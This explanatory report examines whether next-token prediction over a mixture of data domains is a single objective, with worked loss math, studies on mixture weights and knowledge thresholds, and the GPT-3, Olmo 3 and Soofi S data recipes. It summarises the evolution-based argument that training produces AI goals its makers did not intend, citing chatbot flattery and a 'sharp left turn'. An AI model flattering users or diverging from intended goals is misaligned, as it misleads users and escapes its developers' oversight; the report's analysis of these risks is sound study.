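# Pretraining data mixtures and whether next-token prediction is a single objective

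## What does pretraining reward, and why is it compared with natural selection?

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage in building a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model learns to predict text. It receives the beginning of a passage, gives a probability to everything that could come next, and is adjusted slightly according to how well it did. The passages come from web pages, books, code and other sources, and developers choose the proportions, called the data mixture. Changing the mixture affects what the model learns, although the formula for scoring its predictions stays the same.

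Writers on AI risk often compare AI training with natural selection, which favoured organisms that spread their genes but produced humans, who mostly want other things. The comparison usually treats each process as having one objective. Whether predicting a mixture of very different texts counts as one objective depends partly on how predictions are scored and partly on what "one objective" means.

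### Predicting the next token

A language model's input and output are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from Waterloo NLP lecture slides, a model given "The cat sat on the" might assign 0.5 to "mat", 0.3 to "bench" and 0.01 to "dog".

Suppose the passage continues with "mat". The loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to "mat", so it is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If training later raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. If the next word had been "bench", the loss would have been 1.20, and for "dog" 4.61 (logarithms from Thomas, 2025, *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 20*). The loss is zero only when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

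Over a text of $T$ tokens, the next-token loss (also called cross-entropy) is the average of these penalties:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p$ is the probability the model gave it based on the tokens before it. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct token at every position. Course slides from Vassar College (2025) call this self-supervised training.

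A large model learns by adjusting billions of numbers, its parameters, through gradient descent. After each batch of text, the training program calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little, then moves them all a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The model computes a raw score for each token before converting the scores to probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is the probability the model gave that token, minus one if that token actually came next. In the cat example, the slope for "mat" is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the step pushes its score up. The slope is 0.3 for "bench" and 0.01 for "dog", so both scores go down, and the push on "bench" is thirty times as strong as the push on "dog". The program repeats this for every position in an enormous body of text.

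The loss rewards probabilities that match how often each continuation occurs in the training text, so too much confidence raises it. Suppose half of the passages with the same opening continue with "mat" and the other half with "bench". A model that gives 0.9 to "mat" and 0.1 to "bench" has an average loss of 1.20. A model that gives each of them 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69, the lowest of any split. The formula has no term for truth or usefulness, so where the text repeats a popular error, a model lowers its loss by predicting the error.

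### Domains, mixtures and later training

Much of the text comes from the web. The non-profit Common Crawl publishes web snapshots, each containing billions of pages, and developers clean them before use. One cleaned version, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, holds 156 billion tokens of English. Its makers filtered out duplicates, material that is not natural language (such as code), and sentences containing words on a blocklist (Wollowski, 2025, *Large Language Models*).

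To set the proportions of training data, developers sort documents into domains, which are groups they treat as single units, such as code, encyclopedia articles or web pages on health. The mixture weights are the shares of training tokens drawn from each domain, and they sum to one. If the weights were 0.7 for web pages, 0.2 for code and 0.1 for encyclopedia articles, 700 of every 1,000 training tokens would come from web pages. The weights don't have to match how much text exists in each domain. Developers can also set weights without specifying them, since a filter that removes code gives code a weight close to zero. Because the loss is an average over training tokens, a domain with a larger weight counts for more in it.

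The Vassar slides divide language model training into three stages, starting with pretraining. Developers then typically train the model on examples of instructions with good responses, and finally reward or penalise answers that the model writes itself. Those rewards can come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check such as running the tests for a piece of code. In this last stage, called reinforcement learning, the model's score depends on the results of its own output, whereas in pretraining the model is scored on how well it predicts existing text, and its guesses don't affect what comes next in the passage.

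### Natural selection and inclusive genetic fitness

Natural selection happens wherever organisms differ, pass their differences on, and leave more or fewer offspring because of them. Gene variants that help their carriers reproduce become more common over the generations, without anyone planning it. Biologists call this reproductive advantage fitness, and its simplest measure is the number of offspring an organism leaves. Relatives carry copies of the same variants, so in 1964 the biologist William Hamilton introduced inclusive fitness, which also counts the extra offspring that relatives have because of an organism's help, with less weight for more distant relatives. In the debate about AI, inclusive genetic fitness means how well a genotype (an organism's genetic make-up) spreads its genes through both the organism's own offspring and its help to relatives.

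A full sister counts for one half because only variation within the breeding population matters, and a sister has a 50% chance of sharing any particular variant (Yudkowsky, 2007, *Thou Art Godshatter*). The some 95% of human genes that even chimpanzees share therefore don't affect the calculation. Suppose that a variant leads its carrier to raise one child fewer, and that the help this frees up lets a sister raise three more. The net effect is −1 + ½ × 3 = +½, so the variant spreads.

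Natural selection resembles gradient descent in that both accumulate many small changes that improve a score, and both can produce something very complicated that nobody designed part by part. However, gradient descent computes which way to move each parameter, while selection can only sort among the variants that mutation and the shuffling of genes happen to supply.

### The evolution argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the biological half of the argument in the 2007 essay. Before the twentieth century no human being had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so no brain could have aimed at it. Selection instead produced brains that found certain nearer things rewarding, such as sweet food and sex, because these tended to lead to offspring. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get more of what they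 already found rewarding. In Yudkowsky's summary, "One pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire." (A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes by how much an agent wants them.)

In 2022 Yudkowsky turned the argument into a warning about AI in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made evolution the "central analogy" of an essay the same year, *A central AI alignment problem*. Alignment here means getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend. The two then devoted a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to the argument, titled "You Don't Get What You Train For", and published supplements online. The version below combines these writings.

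1. Natural selection optimised the ancestors of humans for one thing, inclusive genetic fitness.
2. The humans who resulted do not pursue fitness as such. They eat because food tastes good, and they invented condoms.
3. There is a general reason for this. An optimising process keeps whatever inner machinery performs well in the conditions at hand. Many different drives can do that, and a drive towards the objective itself is rarely the easiest to find.
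4. The mismatch does little harm until the creature becomes capable enough to reshape its surroundings. Its abilities then carry over to the new conditions, and its agreement with the objective does not.
5. Gradient descent is another process of this kind, with a loss function in the place of fitness.
6. A sufficiently capable AI will therefore pursue goals that its makers did not choose and could not foresee.

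For step 2, Yudkowsky and Soares point to sperm and egg banks in one of the supplements, *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...* The banks gave people a chance at hundreds of offspring, but hardly anyone queued for it. They also describe an informal online poll about a "shady superbeing" who would charge one dollar to put one of the respondent's chromosomes into each of a million children born the next year. Of more than 1,500 people who answered, 48.9% said no, and only 30% would accept at a price of $10,000. Yudkowsky and Soares equate the offer with about 21,739 children, dividing a million by the 46 chromosomes in a human cell. (An ordinary child carries only 23 of a given parent's chromosomes, so the offer is really equivalent to twice that many.) The poll is hardly needed to show that people do not go through life maximising fitness, and Yudkowsky and Soares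 rightly advise against taking it very seriously, since some people may have distrusted the superbeing and the respondents were not a random sample.

The argument depends more on step 3. In another supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain this step with squirrels. Ancestral squirrels with a slight urge to hide nuts survived more winters, and the urge required no idea of winter. Hiding nuts as part of a plan to have descendants would have required a far more sophisticated brain, and squirrels had to survive winters long before such a brain could evolve. They explain human taste buds the same way, since a liking for sugar could evolve much more easily than a concept of nutrition. Their AI example is a robot trained to paint a barn red. It might end up preferring smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner, all of which lead to a red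 barn in training.

Their example from real systems is flattery. Training often reinforced chatbots for pleasing users, and the data did not clearly separate "do what is genuinely helpful" from "do what makes people say it is helpful". These rewards were for a model's own answers, so the example belongs to the later stages of training. The evolution argument is about AI training in general, and next-token prediction does not appear in steps 1 to 6.

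Step 4 depends on which mistakes get corrected. A creature or a model with false beliefs makes wrong predictions, and reality then "hits back", as Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin*. A goal that differs from the objective but leads to good behaviour throughout training produces no error to correct. Soares adds that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, which draws a system towards general competence, but no comparable force draws it towards using that competence for the goal its makers intended. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", in which the system starts to work well far outside the conditions of its training and its behaviour abruptly diverges from that goal.

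Step 5 rests on one case, human evolution. Yudkowsky accepts this but argues that it is the only known case of an outer optimising process producing general intelligence, so anyone who sets it aside should offer something equally weighty in its place. A single case can show that an outcome is possible, but it is much weaker evidence of how often to expect that outcome, so the prediction in step 6 depends heavily on the general reasons in steps 3 and 4.

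Steps 1 and 5 describe the two processes as each having one objective. The wording about evolution is emphatic. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky describes optimisation on a "very exact, very simple loss function" that still failed to make humans want fitness, and says human ancestors were shaped around "this one thing and nothing else". In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write of a "single, unified objective". A reference page on evolution at LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate has taken place, calls relative reproductive fitness "a single clear criterion".

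A footnote to the same supplement, however, describes natural selection as "not a particularly simple or unified process", and according to the 2007 essay there are as many evolutions as species, though only fitness counts within each species. The wording about AI is looser. *AGI Ruin* refers to "an exact loss function", but in the supplement gradient descent amplifies whatever does well on "a set of behavioral metrics". The economist Robin Hanson paraphrased the book's core argument in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) without saying that selection or training has a single objective. In his version, knowing that selection or training produced a mind tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances.

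### Four senses of "a single objective"

The question is difficult partly because "single" can refer to several different properties. This report separates four of them, using labels coined for the purpose.

*One scale* means that everything is scored in the same units, so a gain in one place can make up for a loss in another. In the decathlon, for example, officials convert an athlete's results in ten events into points and add them up.

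*Constancy* means that what earns a reward does not change. The 100-metre sprint is constant, since the fastest runner won a century ago and still wins today. The decathlon is less constant, because officials have revised its points tables several times, so the same ten performances would have earned different totals in different decades.

*Completeness* means that the criterion alone determines what earns a reward. "The heaviest pumpkin wins" is complete, since anyone who knows the rule knows what kind of pumpkin to grow. "The best-selling novel wins" is not, because a writer would also have to know what readers want.

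A reward has *one goal* if a short statement can describe what earns it and an agent could pursue that as an aim. Checkmate, for example, takes a sentence or two to define, and a chess player can plan every move around it.

A contest can have some of these properties without the others. The decathlon scores every event on one scale, but an athlete who knows only that the most points wins still needs the scoring tables to work out how many centimetres in the long jump are worth a second in the 1,500 metres.

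## What does the loss reward when the text comes from several sources?

When training text comes from several domains, the next-token loss is a weighted average of the losses on each of them. The predictions that minimise this average depend on the learner's memory, data and training time. If these were unlimited, the mixture weights would affect predictions mainly at the start of a text, before there are enough words to identify its source. For a real model, the mixture weights can determine whether it learns a set of facts at all.

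### One loss, split by domain

Suppose that training draws passages of equal length from several domains, and let $P_i(x)$ be the probability of passage $x$ in domain $i$. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, define the distribution of the training text as the weighted sum of the domains' distributions, where $w_i$ is the mixture weight of domain $i$:

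$$P_w(x) = \sum_i w_i P_i(x)$$

Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, write the training loss as a weighted sum too. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to the whole passage, which is the product of the probabilities it gives to the tokens one after another. Then

$$L(q) = \sum_i w_i L_i(q), \qquad L_i(q) = -\sum_x P_i(x) \ln q(x)$$

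Each domain loss has a floor. Since $-\ln q$ equals $-\ln P_i + \ln (P_i/q)$, averaging over the passages of domain $i$ gives

$$L_i(q) = H(P_i) + D(P_i \,\|\, q)$$

The first part, the entropy, is the average loss of a predictor that knows the domain's true probabilities. It is above zero because most text could continue in several ways. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. It is zero if the two agree and positive otherwise. Training cannot change the entropies, so it can only reduce the weighted sum of the divergences.

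The same $q$ has to serve every domain, and unless the domains are identical it cannot bring all the divergences to zero at once. The best compromise comes from splitting the logarithm again, this time around the mixture distribution:

$$\sum_i w_i D(P_i \,\|\, q) = \sum_i w_i D(P_i \,\|\, P_w) + D(P_w \,\|\, q)$$

Only the last term depends on the model, and it is zero when $q = P_w$, so an unconstrained learner reproduces the mixture distribution. The other term on the right is the extra loss from not knowing which domain a passage comes from.

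For a small example, suppose that source A answers "yes" with probability 0.8 and source B with probability 0.2, and that nothing comes before the answer. Averaged over many answers, the slope for "yes" is the model's probability $q$ minus how often "yes" is right. That is $q - 0.8$ for A and $q - 0.2$ for B, so A's text pushes a prediction of 0.5 up while B's text pushes it down. If B has weight 0.1, the pushes balance when

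$$0.9\,(q - 0.8) + 0.1\,(q - 0.2) = 0$$

which gives $q = 0.74$. With equal weights they balance at 0.5.

With a prediction of 0.74, the average loss is 0.51 on A's answers and 1.14 on B's. A predictor given the source would have a loss of 0.50 on each. Nearly all the extra loss from the compromise is therefore on the source with the small weight.

### How context cancels the weights

Most tokens do have something before them, and the ideal prediction uses it. The probability of a token after a context $c$ is the mixture's probability of the context and token together, divided by its probability of the context alone. Written out, that is an average of the domains' own predictions:

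$$q(\text{next} \mid c) = \sum_i P(i \mid c)\, P_i(\text{next} \mid c), \qquad P(i \mid c) = \frac{w_i P_i(c)}{\sum_j w_j P_j(c)}$$

The loss rewards weighting each domain's prediction by the probability that the text comes from that domain, given what has appeared so far. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a corpus of Wikipedia and Reddit text. A few Reddit-style sentences raise the probability that the text is from Reddit, so the prediction shifts towards what would come next on Reddit.

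For two sources, the formula is easier to read as odds:

$$\frac{P(B \mid c)}{P(A \mid c)} = \frac{w_B}{w_A} \times \frac{P_B(c)}{P_A(c)}$$

The weights set a fixed starting ratio, while the second factor can grow with every token. Suppose the context is 1,000 times likelier under B, and B has weight 0.1. The odds in favour of B are then 1/9 × 1,000, or about 111 to 1, and the ideal probability of "yes" is 0.205. With equal weights, the odds are 1,000 to 1 and the probability is 0.201. The ideal probabilities for the two mixtures differed by 0.24 before any context, and now differ by about 0.005.

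| Weight of B | Ideal probability of "yes" with no context | After context 1,000 times likelier under B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.201 |
| 0.1 | 0.740 | 0.205 |
| 0.001 | 0.799 | 0.500 |
| 0.000001 | 0.800 | 0.799 |

It takes little text to reach a factor of 1,000. If a passage is a string of independent answers from one source, each "no" is four times as likely under B as under A, so five in a row give a factor of 1,024. A typical run of answers from B includes some "yes" answers, so it takes about eight answers to reach 1,000. Computer code can be identified from even less text.

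A small weight also adds only a limited amount to the loss over a whole document. The mixture gives every passage at least $w_i$ times the probability that domain $i$ gives it, so the ideal learner's total extra loss on a passage from that domain is at most $\ln (1/w_i)$, however long the passage is. For a weight of 0.1 the limit is 2.3, or 0.0023 per token in a document of 1,000 tokens. For a weight of one in a million, the limit is 13.8 in total.

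Context doesn't always cancel the effect of the weights. If a domain has weight zero, no amount of context will make the ideal prediction include it. If two sources write alike until the point where they disagree, the context doesn't indicate which source the text came from, so the ideal prediction at that point stays close to the weighted average. The total added loss over a document may still be tiny, but it falls on exactly the tokens where the sources give different answers.

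Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, tested the theory on sources whose true probabilities they knew. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of coin tosses. Each sequence came from one coin, drawn from a bag of coins with different biases. If the bag holds coins that land heads 25%, 50% and 75% of the time, the formula predicts that the ideal loss on the fair coin starts at 0.693 and rises to 0.707 after one toss, because a single head makes the 75% coin seem more likely. The loss then falls as the tosses even out. The trained networks followed the theoretical curves, including the early rise.

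The loss on the fair coin depends on which other coins are in the bag, even though the fair coin doesn't change. With a very large number of coins, the loss from not knowing the bias roughly halves each time the number of tosses doubles. This is much harder to check for ordinary text, because nobody knows its true probabilities.

### What changes when the model is told the source

Developers can also put a label naming the source in front of each document, so the model doesn't have to infer it. The formula then no longer averages over sources. Castillo and colleagues note that the lowest possible loss falls by the amount of information the label gives about the coming text beyond what the context already gives.

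In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) labelled web pages with their site names, such as en.wikipedia.org, for the first 90% of training and left the labels off for the rest. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average score across ten benchmarks of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens. Its loss on unlabelled text was no better than that of an ordinary model trained on the same 160 billion tokens.

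The labels still affected the model's answers after training. The model got 60.9% right on a test of common sense when the address of the trivia site factmonster.com came before each question, but 53.6% when the address was that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. The questions and the parameters were the same, so the difference came from what the label implied about the kind of text to follow.

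It is less settled which labels help. Gao and colleagues reported that model-generated topics could stand in for web addresses. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with full web addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained normally on 100 billion, while labels for topic, format or quality made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) attributed the difference to the level of detail, since fine-grained labels sped up training and coarse ones did not. This is unsurprising, because a label can lower the ideal loss over a whole document by at most the label's entropy, which for 20 equally common topics is ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. A model can usually infer the topic from a few sentences anyway.

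More recent work uses labels for questions where the right answer depends on the source. In *MAPLE* (2026), keeping the origin of news articles in the training text modestly but consistently improved results on questions whose answer varies from place to place. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes using labels to pretrain a large model, with the content type, language, domain and source in front of each text.

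*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments with artificial languages that labels can also do harm. Five two-way choices of rules gave 32 possible grammars. Some models were trained on plain text, and others had labels for the choices on half of their training texts. Every model was then tested on continuing a text without a label. After a five-token prompt, the model trained on plain text produced a grammatical sequence 81% of the time, and the model trained with all five labels never did. After 25 tokens, the rates were 82% and 83% respectively. A model trained with three of the five labels produced a grammatical sequence 7% of the time after five tokens and 88% after ten.

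Higuchi and colleagues offer an explanation that fits the formula. A model has to learn both how each source continues a text and how to tell which source a text comes from. When a label precedes the text, the model gets less practice at identifying the source. Yet the average next-token losses of these models were almost identical, even when compared position by position. Only one set of predictions is mathematically ideal, but two models can come equally close to it on average and still behave very differently on short prompts.

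### Why the weights matter to a limited learner

So far the weights have mattered little, because an unlimited learner can fit every domain and needs the weights only to guess which domain a text comes from. Byrd and Lipton (2018) found a similar result in image recognition. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, they trained networks to tell cats from dogs while counting mistakes on one class up to 256 times as heavily as mistakes on the other. The class weights affected the networks early in training, but the effect had mostly disappeared after 1,000 passes through the images. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting points.

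A network that can classify every training image correctly doesn't have to trade accuracy on some images for accuracy on others, but a straight line fitted to a curve must be wrong somewhere, and the weights on the data points determine where. Byrd and Lipton found that penalizing large parameters in a network restored some of the effect of weighting the examples, and Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account of why that effect fades without a penalty. Language models are closer to the straight line because they usually see most of their training text only once and cannot store all of it.

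Suppose a model has 100 units of capacity to divide between domains A and B, and that the avoidable loss on each is 1 divided by the capacity it gets. The weighted loss $w_A/x_A + w_B/x_B$, with $x_A + x_B = 100$, is lowest when capacity is divided in proportion to the square roots of the weights. With equal weights, each domain gets 50 units and has an avoidable loss of 0.02. If B's weight falls to 0.1 and A's rises to 0.9, B gets 25 units and its avoidable loss doubles to 0.04. Context does not prevent this, because the model can identify text as coming from B and still lack the capacity to predict it well.

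In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, Li, Gu and Zhang (2026) model pretraining as a division of this kind. To test the idea, they trained models of three sizes on the same mixture of mathematics and general knowledge. Going from the small model to the large one lowered the loss on mathematics 2.4 times as much as going from small to medium, and the loss on knowledge 4.3 times as much. These ratios should be similar if each domain kept the same share of the model as it grew and both had similar learning curves. Li and colleagues conclude that the shares shift as models grow, though learning curves of different shapes could produce the same pattern.

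A more direct experiment shows that a model can learn almost nothing from one source until that source's share of the training text passes a threshold. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) invented 320,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. They mixed the biographies with educational web pages and trained a model with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens. Then they gave it the start of a sentence, such as a person's name followed by "birthplace is", and checked whether it completed the sentence correctly. When biographies made up 10% to 25% of the tokens, the model got almost nothing right. Above 30%, its accuracy rose steadily. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, had near-zero accuracy up to a 30% share and reached 80% accuracy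 at a 40% share.

Gu and colleagues tested whether the small share of biographies had given the 70-million-parameter model too little practice. They trained it sixteen times as long with biographies at 20% of the mixture, so that it saw each one about 3,000 times. Its accuracy stayed near zero.

The model also had enough capacity to store the biographies. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found that well-trained models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and that biographies very similar to these contain just under 48 bits each, not counting the names. By those figures, the biographies of 320,000 people take up about 15 million bits, and a model with 70 million parameters can store about 140 million, roughly nine times as much. Training filled that capacity with patterns from the web.

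Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing the model to somebody packing a bag with the most valuable items that fit. Let $r$ be the share of biographies in the mixture, and $p$ the frequency of each fact within them. Storing one more bit of biography lowers the total loss by $r p$. Storing one more bit about web text lowers it by $(1-r)\,g(M)$, where $g(M)$ is how fast the web loss falls with extra capacity once the model has spent $M$ bits on it. An ideal packer starts on the biographies only when

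$$r p > (1-r)\, g(M)$$

Web text is so varied that a model can always learn more from it, but the returns diminish, so $g(M)$ shrinks as the model grows. The biographical facts are all equally frequent and therefore equally valuable, so they all become worth storing at the same point, which makes accuracy jump.

The same reasoning predicts how frequent a fact must be for a model of a given size to learn it. This threshold frequency should fall as a power of the model's size. The measured web losses predict an exponent of 1.283, and Gu and colleagues observed 1.152. At the observed exponent, a model ten times as large learns facts about 14 times as rare.

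The theory also implies that deleting some of the biographies should help, because each remaining person then comes up more often. With all 1.28 million people in the mixture, the 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of them. Keeping a random 25% raised its accuracy to 24%, and keeping 56% raised it to 40%. When 62.5% were kept, each person was again too rare, and accuracy fell back to near zero.

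Real collections are less uniform than these biographies. In an encyclopedia, some facts lie above the threshold and others below it, so the collection as a whole may show no jump. Gu and colleagues found similar jumps, however, when they replaced part of a mathematics corpus with exercises on the slope of a line. Their models are small by current standards, and larger models have lower thresholds, but knowledge-rich sources are often a very small part of the mixture. They put Wikipedia at under 0.1% of the pretraining tokens for OLMo 2, an openly documented family of models.

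Training time produces a milder version of the effect. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful biographies with seven parts junk biographies, which covered 100 million other people who rarely appeared more than once. After 100 exposures to each useful fact, models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge per parameter as they did without the junk. More exposures helped, but even after 1,000, models trained with the junk stored only about three quarters as much as models trained without it did after 100. Junk that repeated the same few people did no harm. Putting a special token in front of the useful biographies reduced the drop in stored knowledge at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, even though nothing in training identified the token as a marker of valuable text.

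Weights also determine how much of each domain a model sees. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) propose a theory in which part of the loss on a domain depends only on how many tokens that domain supplies, which is its weight times the total number of training tokens. More training shrinks this part of the loss, but faster in some domains than in others. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) concludes that any fixed mixture becomes suboptimal as the amount of training data grows, because the model has little left to learn from the domains it learns quickly, while the slower ones account for most of the remaining error.

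### Is the split trivial?

Splitting the loss by source does not by itself show that pretraining has several objectives, because any average over a collection is a weighted sum of averages over its parts, however the parts are chosen. Sorting documents by whether they contain an even or odd number of characters would also split the next-token loss into a weighted sum of two losses. Similarly, the loss on a single novel is a weighted sum of the losses on its chapters. If having parts were enough to make an objective plural, no average would be a single objective, and we would learn nothing about pretraining from being told it has many objectives.

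A split arguably matters when its parts compete, so that doing better on one means doing worse on another. Even and odd documents don't compete, because the two groups have practically the same distribution. Shifting weight between them leaves the mixture practically unchanged, and whatever a model learns from one group helps equally on the other. Biographies do compete with web pages. In the runs with 410 million parameters, raising the share of biographies to 30% increased the loss on web text by 0.05 and lowered average benchmark scores by about two percentage points, while the model still learned almost no biographies. Part of this decline came from the fixed budget of 32 billion tokens, which left less room for web pages, rather than from limited model capacity. The longer runs are better evidence of competition for capacity, because the model saw the biographies thousands of times and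 still learned the web text instead.

Real domains lie somewhere between these cases. Dai and Zheng assume that all domains share common skills, such as grammar and simple arithmetic, and differ in their rare, specialised ones. Shared skills come up often under any mixture, so a model learns them whatever the weights are, and the specialised skills compete for the remaining capacity. A formula based on this account predicted the losses of one-billion-parameter models across 17 domains with an average error of 1.5%, against 2.2% for the best existing formula. This result supports the account but doesn't prove it, because a formula can predict losses well without describing what causes them. If the account is right, changing the weights has little effect on a model's shared skills and mainly changes how well it learns each specialised one.

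A weakness of this reply is that competition also occurs within domains. Gu and colleagues' threshold applies to single facts, so two entries in the same encyclopedia can compete as much as an encyclopedia and a code library do. If competition made separate objectives, pretraining would have one for every fact. Facts compete because the model has limited capacity and a single total loss to minimise. Competition between domains is therefore compatible with a single objective in the sense of one scale, and the loss provides that scale by adding every domain's errors in the same units.

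Competition does weaken completeness, the idea that the criterion alone determines what earns a reward. For an unlimited learner, "minimise the next-token loss" leaves open little more than what to predict where the context is ambiguous and which domains have any weight at all. For a limited learner, it leaves much more open. Two developers could train the same 410-million-parameter network with the same loss formula on the same two collections of text, one using 30% biographies and the other 40%. The first model would memorise almost none of the biographies, while the second would correctly answer four in five questions about them.

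## Who sets the mixture weights, and to what end?

Developers set the weights, some on purpose and some as a side effect of other decisions. When they choose what to crawl, what to delete and how many copies to keep, they determine how much of each kind of text is available. They then raise some shares and lower others. Training loss can't be used to tell which of two mixtures is better, so developers compare mixtures by another measure, often the results on a set of tests.

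### From crawl to corpus

Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes its training data and recipe along with the models. According to the technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 started with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl containing 252.6 billion documents. Automatic filters removed pages whose addresses were on a blocklist for spam and adult content, pages that were very short, very long or full of symbols, and pages that a language classifier did not recognise as English. That left 38.8 billion documents.

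Two thirds of these documents were exact copies of others, and deleting them left 12.8 billion. Ai2 then removed near-copies, such as the same article under a different header, and cut long passages that recurred across documents. About 9.7 billion documents remained, under 4% of the original number, containing roughly 8 trillion tokens.

Next, one classifier sorted the pages into 24 topics and another scored their quality. The quality classifier was trained on good examples from collections of answered questions and chatbot conversations, and bad examples from general web text. A "high-quality" page is therefore roughly one that resembles a helpful answer. Ai2 divided each topic into 20 quality tiers, which made 480 groups of web pages. It added code, encyclopedia articles, mathematical web pages, papers from the arXiv repository, and PDFs that its own crawler found by starting from academic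 sites. The filters kept 108 million of the 238 million PDFs.

In a pool's natural proportions, each domain's weight equals its share of the tokens. Those shares depend on earlier decisions, such as where to start crawling and whether to deduplicate. If one article appears on 1,000 websites and another on only one, the first counts 1,000 times as much in the loss before deduplication, and the two count equally afterwards. Either weighting could be called natural. Similarly, Ai2's pool would contain fewer scientific PDFs if its crawler had started from government websites.

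### Upsampling and repetition

Developers rarely weight sources by their share of the available tokens. OpenAI published the weights for GPT-3, an early large model, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The table compares them with those shares.

| GPT-3 source | Share of available tokens | Mixture weight | Passes through the source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered Common Crawl | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
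| WebText2 (web pages found through links) | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

For GPT-3, OpenAI sampled more often from the sources its researchers considered better, and accepted that this would cause a little overfitting (memorising repeated text instead of learning general patterns). Training covered Wikipedia more than three times and less than half of the crawled pages.

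Olmo 3 trained on about 5.9 trillion tokens in its main stage, nearly twenty times as many as GPT-3. The last column below shows the tokens used from each source divided by the tokens available.

| Olmo 3 source | Share of pool | Mixture weight | Tokens used ÷ tokens available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Scientific PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
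| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.68 |

The 0.55 figure for web pages is an average across pages that were treated very differently. Ai2 upsampled by quality within each topic. In one example from the report, it discarded the bottom 40% of pages and repeated the top 5% seven times. In separate experiments, upsampling by quality worked better than taking one copy of every page above a quality threshold.

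A model learns less from each further pass through the same data, so there is a limit to how often a source can usefully be repeated. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), the paper on how Ai2 chose its proportions, cites evidence that up to four passes do almost no harm. For Olmo 3, Ai2 avoided going through any domain more than about four to seven times. Such a cap restricts small sources more as training runs get longer. Giving Wikipedia a weight of 3%, as GPT-3 did, would require about 180 billion tokens in a run of six trillion, or 49 passes through the 3.7 billion tokens Ai2 had. A cap of seven passes would limit the weight to 0.43%. Ai2 gave Wikipedia a tenth of that, so the cap can't be the whole reason for its small share.

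Developers can also make up for a shortage of text by producing more. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, a model that a German consortium built with public funding. The developers had far less good German text than English, so they trained on their best German web pages 8.4 times and added German text written by other models and machine translations of English pages. They also set the weight of the large medium-quality tier of English web pages to zero, although those pages were free.

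### A different mixture near the end

Many developers change the mixture late in pretraining, a stage that Ai2 calls midtraining and Droste and colleagues call annealing. By then the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, is usually shrinking. Droste and colleagues argue that the model best consolidates what it reads during this period, so they save their most valuable text for it. Heineman (2026) argues in *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo* that a short final stage also makes good use of excellent datasets that are far too small to matter among trillions of tokens.

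Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, about 1.7% as many as the main stage. Web pages fell from 76% of the mixture to 27%. Code rose to 20% and mathematics to 19%, and other models had written or rewritten most of the mathematics. Another 14% was question-and-answer text, 8% was worked reasoning and 6% was instructions with responses.

Soofi S was trained for much longer on its second mixture, which covered about a quarter of its training tokens. A brief final stage then trained it to handle very long documents.

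| Soofi S category | First 20 trillion tokens | Next 6.6 trillion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English web pages | 50.3% | 36.4% |
| Code | 14.6% | 16.4% |
| Reasoning | 10.4% | 11.8% |
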